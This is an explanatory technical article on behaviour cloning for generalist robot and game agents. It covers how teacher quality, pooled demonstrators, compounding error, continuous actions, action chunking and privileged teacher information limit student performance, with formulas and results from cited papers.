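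Reed and colleagues had already shown that one network can learn Basketball along with the other 49 tasks. They trained a small version of Gato, with 79 million parameters, on Meta-World alone. Over 500 attempts per task, it succeeded 96.6 per cent of the time on average, with 96.4 per cent on Basketball and 97.2 per cent on Handle Press Side.

That model had several advantages over JAT, any of which could account for the difference. It learned from different teachers, covered only one domain and, if the researchers followed their usual procedure, received a demonstration of the task as a prompt. The 96.6 per cent is a success rate, while Gato's 87.0 and JAT's 62.8 are based on returns, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

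*REGENT* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) narrows down the explanations by training a model on a subset of the JAT recordings, with 100,000 steps per task. At each step, the model finds the 19 most similar states in a set of demonstrations of the current task and feeds them, with their actions, to a transformer. It then blends the transformer's output with the action recorded in the nearest state. The recorded action gets a weight of e^(−10d), where d is the distance to that state on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight falls from 0.61 at a distance of 0.05 to 0.05 at a distance of 0.3.

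REGENT scored 0.68 on Basketball, while a JAT model that Sridhar and colleagues retrained on the same subset scored 0.03. The recordings therefore contained enough information to teach the task, but JAT couldn't make good use of them. However, REGENT can consult 100 demonstrations of the task while it acts. These identify the task but also come close to supplying the right action, so REGENT's success doesn't prove that JAT was confused about which task it was doing.

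The averages by domain suggest that confusion between tasks is at least part of the problem. REGENT beat the retrained JAT by 0.82 to 0.28 on Meta-World, where tasks are easy to mix up. It was slightly behind on BabyAI, at 0.51 to 0.58, and on MuJoCo, at 0.36 to 0.37, where the instruction or the body normally identifies the task. Atari fits this pattern less well, because REGENT led by 0.29 to 0.13 even though a single frame is enough to identify the game. The averages also need some caution, because the paper gives identical scores for several tasks with similar names, such as Push and Push Back, which looks like an error.

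### What happens when only the teacher changes?

On Meta-World, JAT tended to score higher on tasks where the expert it learned from performed consistently. In 30 of the 50 tasks, the standard deviation of the expert's returns was below 10 per cent of their average, and JAT's scores on those tasks average 0.69. On the other 20 tasks, they average 0.47. The expert's inconsistency may not have caused the lower scores, because a difficult task can make the expert erratic and also be difficult to copy. There are also large exceptions to the pattern, as JAT scored below 0.25 on five of the 30 tasks with consistent experts.

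Separating these causes would require training students on the same task from teachers who fail at different rates, with everything else kept equal. Neither the Gato paper nor the JAT paper includes this experiment, so their results show only correlations.

A generalist can still perform worse than its teachers when their failures are removed from its training data. *UniDex-ViTac* (2026) describes ten specialists, each trained to handle one object with a robot hand, and one generalist trained only on their successful episodes. The generalist succeeded in 68.3 per cent of attempts, 26 percentage points below the specialists' average. With a coffee can, it succeeded in 68.0 per cent of attempts, compared with 98.2 for the specialist, and with a sugar box, 56.0 per cent compared with 89.8. The specialists had privileged information, which may explain much of the difference.

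Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, came closer to the missing experiment. They took recordings of two experienced and two inexperienced people using a simulated robot arm to place a square nut on a rod, and trained behaviour-cloning policies on sets of 12 to 100 demonstrations. The inexperienced pair's share of each set ranged from none to all.

Models trained on 100 demonstrations from the experienced pair succeeded in 55 per cent of attempts within 25 seconds, compared with 35 per cent for models trained on 100 from the inexperienced pair. When Guo and colleagues allowed 100 seconds, the success rates were 57 and 52 per cent. Most of the apparent difference in skill was a difference in speed, which the models had copied from the demonstrators. On a second task, moving a can between bins, the extra time removed only about a quarter of the gap in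 how many demonstrations the two groups of models needed to perform equally well.

The mixed data gave a more surprising result. Students trained on half of each succeeded in 47 per cent of attempts within 100 seconds, which is worse than students trained on either group alone. The researchers also expressed this as a number of demonstrations. Let k be how many times as many demonstrations a dataset needs to match one from the experienced pair. If every demonstration kept its value in a mixture, a dataset with a share p from the inexperienced pair would need

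$$\frac{1}{k_{\text{mix}}} = (1-p) + \frac{p}{k_{\text{inexperienced}}}$$

Within 25 seconds, the inexperienced pair's k was 1.55, so an even mixture should need 1.22 times as many demonstrations. It needed about 1.38 times as many, 13 per cent more than expected. The inexperienced pair's recordings were nearly twice as long and so supplied more training examples, but the mixture still needed the extra demonstrations when the researchers gave every demonstration equal weight.

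Low action consistency is a plausible cause, because each person has their own way of doing the task. Mixing demonstrations from the two experienced people also hurt performance. With 40 demonstrations, models trained on just one of them did better than models trained on both, by a margin that would raise a 40 per cent success rate to about 55. Data from two good demonstrators with different habits can therefore be worse than data from one, which matters for generalist datasets that pool many demonstrators. But the study compares people of different skill and speed, and it doesn't vary how often the recorded attempts fail. Each model also learned only one task.

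Data quality has been easier to vary in work on other learning methods. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) ranked demonstrations by return and trained on the best or worst 60 to 90 per cent. On a simple pole-balancing task, both methods it tested still outperformed the best demonstration when the data got worse. Neither method is plain behaviour cloning, so the result doesn't carry over to Gato or JAT.

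How a student model learns from its teachers also affects how well it performs. In *Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Flow-Based Vision-Language-Action Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) merged specialist teachers into one student, using the teachers' actions in situations that the student itself had reached. On Meta-World's 50 tasks, this beat two alternatives by 3.4 to 4.2 percentage points. In one of those alternatives, the student imitated actions the teachers had generated.

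A student that matches its teacher on average may still not have learned everything the teacher can do. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) reports that an expert and its student both succeeded in every attempt at normal speed. At double speed, the expert's success rate fell to 84 per cent and the student's to 53 per cent, although the demonstrations included that speed.

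A benchmark from *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) now makes the missing experiment practical. It has 28 simulated manipulation tasks, with scripted teachers that imitate the way people move. Researchers can set how fast a teacher works, how often it makes mistakes and how many situations it covers, then generate up to 200,000 steps of data per second. Park and Levine have used it to isolate the effect of dataset size. On two tasks, students trained on 30,000 or 50,000 episodes did slightly worse than students trained on 10,000 from the same teacher, and making the model four times as large didn't remove the effect.

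## How does a teacher's failure rate pass to the student?

A student that copied its teachers perfectly would fail as often as they do on average, but real students usually fail more often. Some training methods blend the teachers' actions into one that no teacher would take. The student also makes its own mistakes, which can do more harm the longer an episode lasts.

### What a student learns from pooled teachers

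Suppose several teachers perform the same task, and teacher k supplies a share w_k of the episodes. In state s, meaning everything the student can observe at that moment, teacher k takes action a with probability π_k(a|s). Let d_k(s) be the average number of timesteps per episode that teacher k spends in that state. A dataset of N episodes then contains about

$$n(s,a) = N\sum_k w_k\, d_k(s)\,\pi_k(a\mid s)$$

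examples of action a in state s.

Behaviour cloning minimises the negative log-probability of the recorded actions, so state s adds −Σ n(s,a) log π(a|s) to the loss, summed over the actions. The student's probabilities must add up to 1, which means it can raise one only by lowering another. At the minimum no such trade reduces the loss, and this requires the ratio n(s,a)/π(a|s) to be the same for every action. The student's probabilities are therefore proportional to the counts:

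$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, d_k(s)\,\pi_k(a\mid s)}{\sum_k w_k\, d_k(s)}$$

This is an average of the teachers' action distributions, weighted by how often each teacher visits the state. The result holds when there is plenty of data, the network is flexible enough to fit each state separately, and training reaches the minimum. In a state that no teacher visits, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the data doesn't determine what the student does there.

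Suppose two teachers each supply half the episodes of the button task. When the gripper is just above the button, the first pushes down with a probability of 0.9 at each timestep and the second with a probability of 0.3. The first therefore spends an average of 1.11 timesteps there (1/0.9) and the second 3.33 (1/0.3). Because the second teacher supplies three-quarters of the examples from that state, the student learns to push with a probability of 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45, which is lower than the teachers' average of 0.6.

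The student then hovers for 1/0.45 = 2.22 timesteps, halfway between its teachers. In general, a student that matches the formula starts in the same states as the teachers and takes each action at their combined rate, so it visits every state as often as they do on average. Its success rate is therefore the average of theirs, weighted by their shares of the episodes. This requires the student to sample actions from its probabilities and to observe everything that affects what happens next, such as the time left.

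For a student with a memory, like Gato, the state includes the recent history. The weight w_k d_k(s) then reflects how likely teacher k is to have produced that history. If only one teacher approaches the button from above, a student that has started from above will continue as that teacher would. Over an episode, the student tends to settle into one teacher's behaviour.

### When two good actions average to a bad one

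The formula applies to students that predict a probability for every action. A student trained on squared error, as JAT is for continuous actions, instead produces a single action u for each state, chosen to minimise the sum of n(s,a)(a − u)². The u that minimises this sum is the mean of the recorded actions, which may be an action that no teacher took.

Suppose an obstacle sits between the gripper and the button. One teacher steers left with a command of −0.8, the other steers right with 0.8, and both always succeed. Each supplies half the training examples. If the student copies either teacher, its squared error is 0 on half the examples and 1.6², or 2.56, on the other half, for an average of 1.28. If it steers straight ahead, its squared error is 0.64 on every example. Training therefore favours steering straight ahead, which can produce a student that hits the obstacle every time.

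Averaging does no harm when the actions are close together. Commands of 0.6 and 0.8 average to 0.7, which is probably fine, and if the difference is only noise, the average may be better than either command. Averaging causes problems when the teachers use distinct strategies and the average is a bad action that lies between them.

Gato avoids the problem because it predicts a probability for each of its action bins, so it can give high probability to both left and right and almost none to the middle. It also predicts the components of an action one after another, so it can avoid combining one teacher's shoulder movement with the other's elbow movement. Diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into an action, can represent several strategies too. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) notes that this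 ability is the usual argument for using them.

### Two teachers who succeed 95 and 55 per cent of the time

Suppose one teacher succeeds in 95 per cent of its episodes and the other in 55 per cent, and each supplies half of the dataset. A student that imitates each teacher in half of its own episodes, matching the dataset, succeeds 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 75 per cent of the time. Recording more episodes in the same proportions doesn't change this figure.

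A prompt can. If the student receives a recording of a successful episode, that episode is more likely to have come from the better teacher. By Bayes' rule, the probability is

$$P(\text{better teacher}\mid\text{success}) = \frac{0.95}{0.95+0.55} \approx 0.63$$

A student that imitates the two teachers in these new proportions succeeds 0.63 × 0.95 + 0.37 × 0.55, or about 80 per cent of the time. The gain equals the variance of the teachers' success rates divided by their mean (0.04/0.75, about five points), so prompting with a successful episode doesn't help if the teachers are equally good. Prompting with five successful episodes from the same teacher would raise the student's success rate to about 93 per cent, but Gato's context window seldom has room for even one.

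These figures assume that both teachers face the same starting positions and that the student copies them without error. They also assume that each training prompt came from the same teacher as the episode after it, as in Gato, and that the prompts included failures. If a filter had removed the failures, 63 per cent of the remaining episodes would come from the better teacher, and a successful prompt would add no information.

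A prompt may also identify the teacher by showing its habits, such as an approach from above. If successful prompts are picked at random, the average success rate is still 80 per cent, because 37 per cent of them come from the weaker teacher. A user who knows which recordings are the better teacher's can pick one of those and get 95 per cent.

### Adding the student's own slips

No student copies perfectly. Suppose it takes a wrong action in 0.1 per cent of timesteps, any such slip ruins the episode, and slips are independent of one another and of the teacher's failures. If the teacher succeeds with probability p, the student succeeds in an episode of T steps with probability

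$$p\,(1-\varepsilon)^T, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.001$$

For a teacher that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, this gives a success rate of about 81 per cent over 100 steps and 60 per cent over 400. The teacher's failures and the student's slips lower the rate about equally over 100 steps, but over 400 the slips lower it by 30 percentage points and the teacher's failures by only 10. In the longer episodes, a more accurate student would therefore help more than a better teacher. To stay within one point of this teacher over 400 steps, the student could make only about one slip in 36,000 steps.

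The assumption that every slip is fatal is pessimistic. If the student recovers from half of its slips, it succeeds about 74 per cent of the time over 400 steps. Its ability to recover depends on whether the data shows what to do after a slip, and recordings of a skilled teacher often don't.

### Why the loss can grow with the square of the length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the standard analysis of this problem. Let each timestep carry a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost of an episode of T steps. If the student's action differs from the teacher's with probability ε, averaged over the states that the teacher visits, then

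$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to go wrong. The student follows the same path as the teacher until its first wrong action, so the probability that it ever leaves that path is at most Tε. The other factor comes from how long the effects of a mistake can last. Once off the path, the student may reach states that the teacher never showed, where a low error on the teacher's states doesn't guarantee that it will act well. In the worst case, it incurs the maximum loss at every remaining step of the episode, for at most T steps.

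With a slip rate of 0.1 per cent, a student that never recovers loses on average 4.9 of 100 steps but 70.5 of 400, so an episode four times as long loses more than 14 times as many steps. If only success at the end counts, the bound loses one factor of T and becomes Tε, so the success rate can drop by at most 10 percentage points over 100 steps and 40 over 400. In the example above, it dropped by about 9 and 30 points.

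Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, because some problems do produce quadratic growth. They also observed the cause in two video games. In a kart-racing game, a student trained on a person's laps kept falling off the track, and training it on more laps didn't help, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover.

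In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planner with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the data never showed what to do when right up against one. The student sometimes ended up in that position and stayed stuck. The teacher's skill was part of the problem, since a clumsier player would have bumped into obstacles and shown how to get free.

Compounding error is still a practical concern. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists it among the main problems that undermine learned robot policies in use, alongside conditions that differ from the training data.

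### Letting the teacher correct the student

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The teacher first performs the task, and a student trains on the recordings. The student then performs the task, and for every state it reaches, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken. A new student trains on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the researchers keep the student that does best in validation. The teacher can also take some of the actions in early rounds, when the student would otherwise spend much of its time in useless states.

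The guarantee for DAgger replaces one factor of T with a number u:

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + uT\varepsilon + \text{a constant}$$

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the future cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can always get back on course within about five steps, u is about 5. Over 400 steps with ε at 0.1 per cent, uTε is 2, while T²ε is 160. If a wrong action is irreversible, such as dropping a glass, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than T²ε.

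The two values of ε aren't quite comparable, because DAgger's is measured on the states the students reach. These may be more varied and harder to learn, so the real advantage could be smaller.

In the kart game, DAgger used one lap of data, about 1,000 examples, in each round. After five rounds the student almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. SMILe, an earlier method that gradually replaces the teacher's control with the student's, produced about two falls per lap even after 20 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the student trained with DAgger travelled about 3,000 of the roughly 4,250 units in each stage. It learned to free itself from obstacles because the dataset included the moments when it was stuck.

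The gain was smaller on a handwriting task, where the student read a word letter by letter and used its previous guess as a clue. Accuracy rose from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent. Only a small part of the input depended on the student's own earlier output, so a wrong guess was unlikely to cause another.

DAgger reduces the errors that the student adds, but its bound is still relative to J(teacher), so the teacher's failures pass to the student. DAgger also needs a teacher that can give an action for any state the student reaches. A trained network or a script can often do this, which is why the game experts in *Actor-Mimic* were suitable. People find it harder, because they have to name the right action without being in control.

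### When episode length stops mattering

For 14 years, the quadratic bound was the standard argument against plain behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it is often too pessimistic. For a teacher that always takes the same action in the same state, they proved that behaviour cloning with the log-probability loss satisfies

$$J(\text{teacher}) - J(\text{student}) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

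In this formula, J is expected reward instead of cost, R is the largest total reward an episode can bring, n is the number of recorded episodes, |Π| is the number of policies the network can represent, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Episode length doesn't appear in the formula. With R = 1, a million possible policies, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 episodes, the student loses at most 1.4 percentage points, whether an episode lasts 100 steps or 400. Real networks can represent far more than a million policies, so the 1.4 figure is only an illustration.

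The older analysis holds the error per step constant as the episode gets longer. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of episodes and bound the chance that the student disagrees with the teacher at any step of an episode. An episode four times as long contains four times as many examples, and a network that uses the same weights at every step can learn from all of them, so its error per step can be a quarter as large. In the slip example, a rate of 0.025 per cent over 400 steps gives 81 per cent, the same as 0.1 per cent over 100 steps.

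The result requires the total reward to stay bounded as episodes get longer. This holds if only success is rewarded. If every step can earn up to 1 point, the maximum total reward R equals the number of steps, and the possible loss grows in proportion to episode length. The student must also share its weights across timesteps, as nearly all modern networks do. If it uses a separate policy for each step, the loss can again grow quadratically with episode length.

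The third condition is that the network can represent the teacher's policy. It can't if, for instance, the teacher acts on information the student doesn't have. Some error per step then remains however much data there is, and the older bound can apply to that error.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory with students that had the same architecture as their teachers. After they rescaled the rewards to keep the total constant, the student's shortfall did not grow with episode length on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged body, or on the Atari game Beam Rider. It did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences need a more complex policy.

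Episode length can still affect the bound if researchers record a fixed number of steps, because the bound depends on the number of episodes. JAT's Atari recordings contain about 500,000 steps per game, so a game with episodes ten times as long has a tenth as many episodes and a bound ten times looser. This may have contributed to JAT's poor result in Breakout, where good episodes are long, though nobody has tested that explanation.

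Even if each teacher is perfectly consistent, a student trained on pooled data from several teachers sees different actions in the same state, as if from one teacher that acts partly at random. For such teachers, Foster and colleagues proved that the loss can shrink in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of episodes. Halving it can then take four times as many episodes instead of twice as many. The size of the 1/√n term depends on how much the teacher's choice of action affects the expected return. The term vanishes if two teachers take different routes that work equally well, but stays large if the data mixes good and bad choices.

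According to this theory, differences in skill between teachers slow learning more than differences in habit do. The nut-and-rod experiments by Guo and colleagues don't fully fit this, because mixing two experienced people's demonstrations also hurt performance. But the students in those experiments had continuous actions and at most 100 demonstrations, and may not have been able to represent the mixture well.

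The same paper also shows that, under its conditions, no method that consults the teacher during training, including DAgger, can beat behaviour cloning on every problem. Consulting the teacher can still help a great deal on some problems. In one constructed example, the teacher's first move follows a very complicated pattern, but a wrong first move is easy to correct. Behaviour cloning needs many episodes to learn the pattern, whereas DAgger needs only a few to learn the correction.

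### Why continuous actions are harder

The results so far depend on the student being able to take exactly the same action as the teacher. It can do this when the action is a button press, but if the action is a motor command of 0.3172, it will almost always be slightly off, so by the older measure it is wrong at every step. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a student that learns a simple function to within a distance of 1/n but has a 100 per cent chance of not matching it exactly. For continuous actions, the relevant question is whether small errors fade or grow.

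A student's errors can grow exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues give a one-dimensional sketch in which the student should keep a quantity x at 0. At each step, x becomes either ρx + u or −ρx + u, where u is the student's action and ρ is slightly more than 1. The student doesn't know which sign applies. If it responds smoothly, its action near 0 is roughly u = kx for some number k, so each step multiplies the error by either k + ρ or k − ρ. For any k, at least one of these has an absolute value of ρ or more. With ρ = 1.05, an error of 0.001 can grow to 0.13 after 100 steps and to 17 after 200.

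Dividing the actions into bins doesn't solve this. Gato's bins are about 0.002 wide, so rounding alone can introduce an error of 0.001, and Simchowitz and colleagues point out that these errors can also compound exponentially.

Their main theorem is more surprising because it applies even when the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out by themselves, and the teacher keeps it stable. They construct two such systems that look identical in the demonstrations because the teacher never strays in the direction that would reveal the difference. The teacher's way of controlling one system would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not match the recorded actions. If a smooth student without memory matches those actions well, it must amplify errors in at least one of the systems, by a factor that grows at least as fast as 1.05 to the power of the episode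 length until it reaches a ceiling.

The theorem applies to any student that learned only from the recordings, including by offline reinforcement learning. In simulations of such a system, the student's prediction error on held-out data fell during training while its performance got worse, and random actions eventually did better than every learned policy. The random actions didn't depend on the state, so they couldn't feed an error back into the system.

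These are constructed worst cases. Foster and colleagues saw no growth with length in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. But the theorem shows that exponential growth is possible even with a good teacher, a well-behaved system and a low training loss. If the system is unstable without control, like a body balancing on two legs, then in some problems no method can avoid that growth using the teacher's recordings alone.

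Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the recorded states are spread widely enough around the teacher's usual path and the teacher recovers from disturbances.

### Predicting actions in chunks and adding noise

Many robot models, including π0.7, predict a short run of future actions, called a chunk. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) showed that chunking can stop errors from compounding if the system is stable without feedback. The robot doesn't react to new observations while it carries out a chunk, so it can't react wrongly to its own errors. The system's stability then lets those errors fade. If the chunks are long enough, the total error in use is at most a constant multiple of the total error on the teacher's data, however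 long the episode is.

The robot has to execute the chunk of actions it predicts to get most of the benefit. In a simulated tool-hanging task, a student trained on 100 demonstrations from a trained policy succeeded much more often when it executed several predicted actions before observing again. Predicting a long chunk but executing only its first action helped much less. The teacher was deterministic and the student observed the full state, so neither mixed strategies in the demonstrations nor information missing from the student's observations can explain the improvement.

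Chunking relies on stability, which many robot arms get from a low-level controller. The model chooses a position for the gripper, and the controller moves the arm there and corrects small disturbances. HalfCheetah, a simulated running body, has no such controller, and simple chunking performed very badly on it.

For systems like HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the demonstrations instead. In some episodes, they add random noise to the teacher's action before it reaches the motors, but record the action the teacher intended. The noise pushes the body off its usual path, and the recording shows how the teacher brings it back. If the teacher and the system respond smoothly and the teacher can recover, the student's error grows by at most a factor proportional to the episode length, not exponentially. On HalfCheetah, this worked about as well as DAgger, and the teacher did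 not have to see the student's attempts.

When noise is deliberately added to a teacher's actions, the dataset must record the actions the teacher intended. When Zhang and colleagues recorded the noisy actions instead, the largest noise level ruined the student's performance. A weak teacher's mistakes are likewise a poor substitute for deliberate noise, because the dataset records them as correct actions. The dataset must also include some episodes without noise, because noise shifts the teacher's average path, and a student trained only on noisy episodes can keep an error that more data won't remove.

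The table sets out the assumptions that separate these results.

| Result | Actions | Main assumptions | Effect of episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Student can match them exactly | Fixed error per step on the teacher's states | Loss grows up to quadratically |
| DAgger, Ross and colleagues | Student can match them exactly | Teacher labels the student's states and recovers quickly | Loss grows linearly |
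| Foster and colleagues | Student can match them exactly | Fixed number of episodes, consistent teacher that the network can represent, shared weights | None if total reward is bounded |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous | Smooth student without memory, narrow data, unknown system | Error can grow exponentially, up to a ceiling |
| Chunking, Zhang and colleagues | Continuous | System stable without feedback, long enough chunks | No extra growth beyond the total error on the teacher's data |
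| Noise, Zhang and colleagues | Continuous | Smooth system, teacher that recovers, some clean episodes | Multiplies the error at most linearly |

A generalist may have to work under several of these conditions. JAT's tasks include Atari games played with button presses, an arm that moves its gripper in small steps, and running bodies whose joints the model drives directly. If Zhang and colleagues' results carry over, executing long chunks would probably help with the arm and hurt with the running bodies, so using one chunk length for all tasks would be a poor choice.

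## What goes wrong when the teacher is a script or sees more than the student?

Scripted policies are appealing teachers because they can record thousands of episodes overnight and rarely fail. However, many scripts use information the student can't observe, and a script that never makes a mistake never shows how to recover from one. Either problem can make the student far less successful than the script, even if the script succeeds every time.

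### How scripted teachers work

The BabyAI bot keeps a stack of goals and always works on the top one. If the instruction is to open a locked door, the bot puts "fetch the key" on top of "open the door", and if a box is in the way, it puts "move the box" on top of both. When the bot finishes a goal, it returns to the one underneath. It receives the instruction as a ready-made structure, so it doesn't have to interpret the English sentence that the student reads.

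Meta-World comes with a hand-written controller for each task. The button-pressing controller lines up the gripper with the button and then pushes. It rereads both positions at every timestep, so it corrects itself if something knocks the arm aside.

A motion planner searches for a collision-free path from the arm's current pose to a target pose. It needs the shape and position of every object, which a simulator can supply exactly. Many planners search by trying random poses, so they may pass an obstacle on the left in one episode and on the right in the next, even if the scenes are almost identical. This lowers the action consistency of the data, and a student trained on squared error may steer straight at the obstacle as a result.

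Generators such as MimicGen adapt a human demonstration to new object positions. They preserve the hand's motion relative to the object it is dealing with. If T is the recorded pose of the hand, A₀ the pose of the object in the recording and A its pose in the new scene, the new pose of the hand is

$$T_{\text{new}} = A\,A_0^{-1}\,T$$

If a mug stands 20 centimetres further to the right, the reaching motion shifts 20 centimetres to the right, and if the mug is turned by 90 degrees, the motion turns with it. Qian, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *OneDemo* that turning the motion can require a pose the arm can't reach, and may be unnecessary if the object is symmetrical. MimicGen and its two-armed successor DexMimicGen reduce the problem by choosing suitable segments from several demonstrations.

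### A key the student can't see

Suppose a bot uses the whole map of a grid world to fetch a key. It starts in the middle of a corridor, four steps from the room at either end, and the key is equally likely to be in either room. The bot always walks straight to the key. The student sees only a seven-by-seven window, which shows neither room from the starting square.

The bot goes left in half the recordings and right in the other half, for no reason the student can observe, so the student learns to choose each direction with probability 0.5. If it has a memory, it then keeps going, because no recorded bot ever turned round in the corridor. Half the time it arrives in an empty room, and the data contains no example of what to do there because the bot never entered one.

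A policy that searched would try one room and, if the key wasn't there, try the other. It would always find the key, in four steps half the time and 12 the other half. The student has never seen a search, so it succeeds about half the time, or a fifth of the time if there are five rooms. Success filtering removes nothing, because every recorded episode succeeded, and more recordings would only show the same behaviour.

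A student that imitates two teachers equally often can match their average performance. But the student in the corridor does worse than the bot, even though it goes left exactly as often, because its choice doesn't depend on where the key is.

The real BabyAI bot seems to have less of an advantage than this imaginary one. Gallouédec and colleagues say it has access to the full state, and warn that a student may therefore be unable to match it. The bot's code does read the grid directly, but it tracks which squares have come into view. The bot heads only for objects on those squares and explores if it hasn't yet seen the one it needs.

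JAT's scores fit this description. On Find Obj S5, where the object can be in any of several rooms, the bot and JAT both averaged a return of 0.95. BabyAI's reward shrinks with every step, so JAT must have been about as fast as the bot, which would be unlikely if the bot had known where the object was. On Key Corridor, which also requires a search, JAT's expert-normalised score was 0.94. JAT did much worse on levels with long, compound instructions, such as Synth Seq (0.52) and Boss Level (0.53), where hidden objects are probably not the main difficulty.

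The Farama Foundation's *BabyAI GoTo* page offers two sets of recordings by the bot, one standard and one whose name indicates full observations. Training one student on each would show more directly how much the limited view lowers performance.

### The imitation gap

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, gave a formal account of the problem. Let s be the full state of the world, including its history, and let f(s) be the part that the student observes. If the student can represent every policy that depends only on its observations, and training reaches the minimum, then imitation produces

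$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a\mid o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a\mid S)\;\big|\;f(S)=o\big]$$

The right-hand side is the teacher's policy averaged over all the states that look the same to the student, weighted by how often each occurs in training. Weihs and colleagues use the term "imitation gap" for the difference between this average and the teacher's policy.

One example is a line of squares numbered −10 to 10, with a goal at one end or the other. The agent starts in the middle, and the student can see only one square ahead. The teacher knows where the goal is and needs 10 steps. The student's best policy is to walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. But if the training states come from an agent that explores at random, the student learns to step left or right with equal probability until it sees an end. It then needs 91 steps on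 average.

DAgger, in which the teacher labels the states that the student reaches, would therefore only partly solve the problem of the hidden key. When the student entered an empty room, the teacher would direct it to the other room, so it would learn to turn back. In the corridor, however, the teacher's advice would still depend on the key's position, which the student could not infer from its own earlier steps. The student could wander back and forth before reaching either room.

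Privileged information can also hide the best strategy altogether. In a task that Weihs and colleagues call Poisoned Doors, the first door opens only with a fixed code, which the agent has to discover by trial and error, and gives a reward of 1. One of the other doors gives a reward of 2, and the rest give −2. The good door changes from episode to episode. A teacher that knows which door is good opens it at once and never touches the code. A student that imitates this teacher picks at random among the doors without a code. With N doors its average reward is

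$$\frac{2 - 2(N-2)}{N-1} = -\frac{2(N-3)}{N-1}$$

which is about −0.67 for four doors. Without privileged information, the best policy is to learn the code and earn 1 every time. In the experiments, the imitation methods reached −0.59 at best. Following imitation with reinforcement learning is no easy way out, because the student has learned to avoid the door with the code and would have to enter the whole code by chance.

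Weihs and colleagues also varied how much further the teacher could see than the student on a two-dimensional version of the line task. When both could see equally far, behaviour cloning came close to the best result possible for that view. Letting the teacher see even slightly further made the student much worse. The largest differences in view didn't always produce the worst students, though, so the size of the difference alone doesn't predict how badly the student will do.

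The damage can also be small. In *Outcome-Sensitive Motion Search for Impact-Aware Dexterous Catching*, Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm and hand to catch flying objects softly. The teacher had the full state of the simulator and succeeded in 85.2 per cent of attempts. Its student received only a history of observations that a real robot could make, including the object's position, and succeeded in 83.8 per cent. The student could probably infer much of what the teacher knew, because a few successive positions reveal an object's speed and direction. The teacher's extra information does most harm when it changes the right action and the student cannot infer it.

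### Closing the gap

The simplest remedy is to give the student the information it lacks, for example through another camera or a longer memory. A memory helps only if the missing fact has already appeared in the student's observations, so it doesn't reveal a key in a room the student hasn't entered.

Another remedy is to change the teacher. A script can search the rooms as the student must, and the BabyAI bot does roughly this by heading only for objects on squares that have come into view. Some researchers train teacher and student together so that the teacher learns behaviour the student can copy, but this only works if the teacher can still learn.

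Weihs and colleagues' own method, ADVISOR, decides state by state whether the student should imitate the teacher or learn from reward. It adds a second output to the student's network and trains that output by imitation alone. If it can predict the teacher's action, the student probably has the information it needs. The loss combines the two kinds of learning:

$$L = w(s)\,L_{\text{imitation}} + (1-w(s))\,L_{\text{reward}}, \qquad w(s)=e^{-\alpha d(s)}$$

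Here d(s) is the distance between the teacher's action probabilities and the second output's predictions, and α controls how quickly the weight falls as d grows. The experiments used the Kullback–Leibler divergence for d, so if the teacher always takes the same action in a given state, w equals p^α, where p is the predicted probability of that action. With α = 4, a prediction of 0.95 gives imitation a weight of 0.81. In the corridor with the hidden key, p is 0.5 and the weight drops to 0.06, so the student learns almost entirely from reward.

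On Poisoned Doors, ADVISOR earned the full reward of 1. Weihs and colleagues also tested it on navigation in realistic simulated buildings, with these success rates in per cent at the end of training:

| Training method | Reach a given point | Find a given object |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 79.0 | 31.6 |
| Imitation only | 76.7 | 13.6 |
| Both, with fixed weights | 78.2 | 19.8 |
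| ADVISOR | 88.2 | 29.9 |

Imitation did worst when the agent had to find an object, as one would expect when the teacher already knows the shortest path. ADVISOR recovered most of the loss but finished slightly behind pure reinforcement learning. It learned faster, however. After a tenth of the training, its success rate was 22.7 per cent, compared with 11.1 per cent for pure reinforcement learning.

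ADVISOR also helped when the teacher gave random advice near the goal. In a grid world with rivers of lava, ADVISOR scored 0.94 out of 1, while imitation alone scored 0.02. The student can't predict random advice any better than advice based on facts hidden from it, so ADVISOR gives imitation less weight in both cases.

ADVISOR requires the student to act in the environment and receive rewards, so a model like Gato or JAT couldn't use it during ordinary training. One variant replaces the live teacher with recorded demonstrations, but it still needs the student's own attempts. With an offline dataset alone, the practical choices are to record a less privileged teacher or to give the student more to observe.

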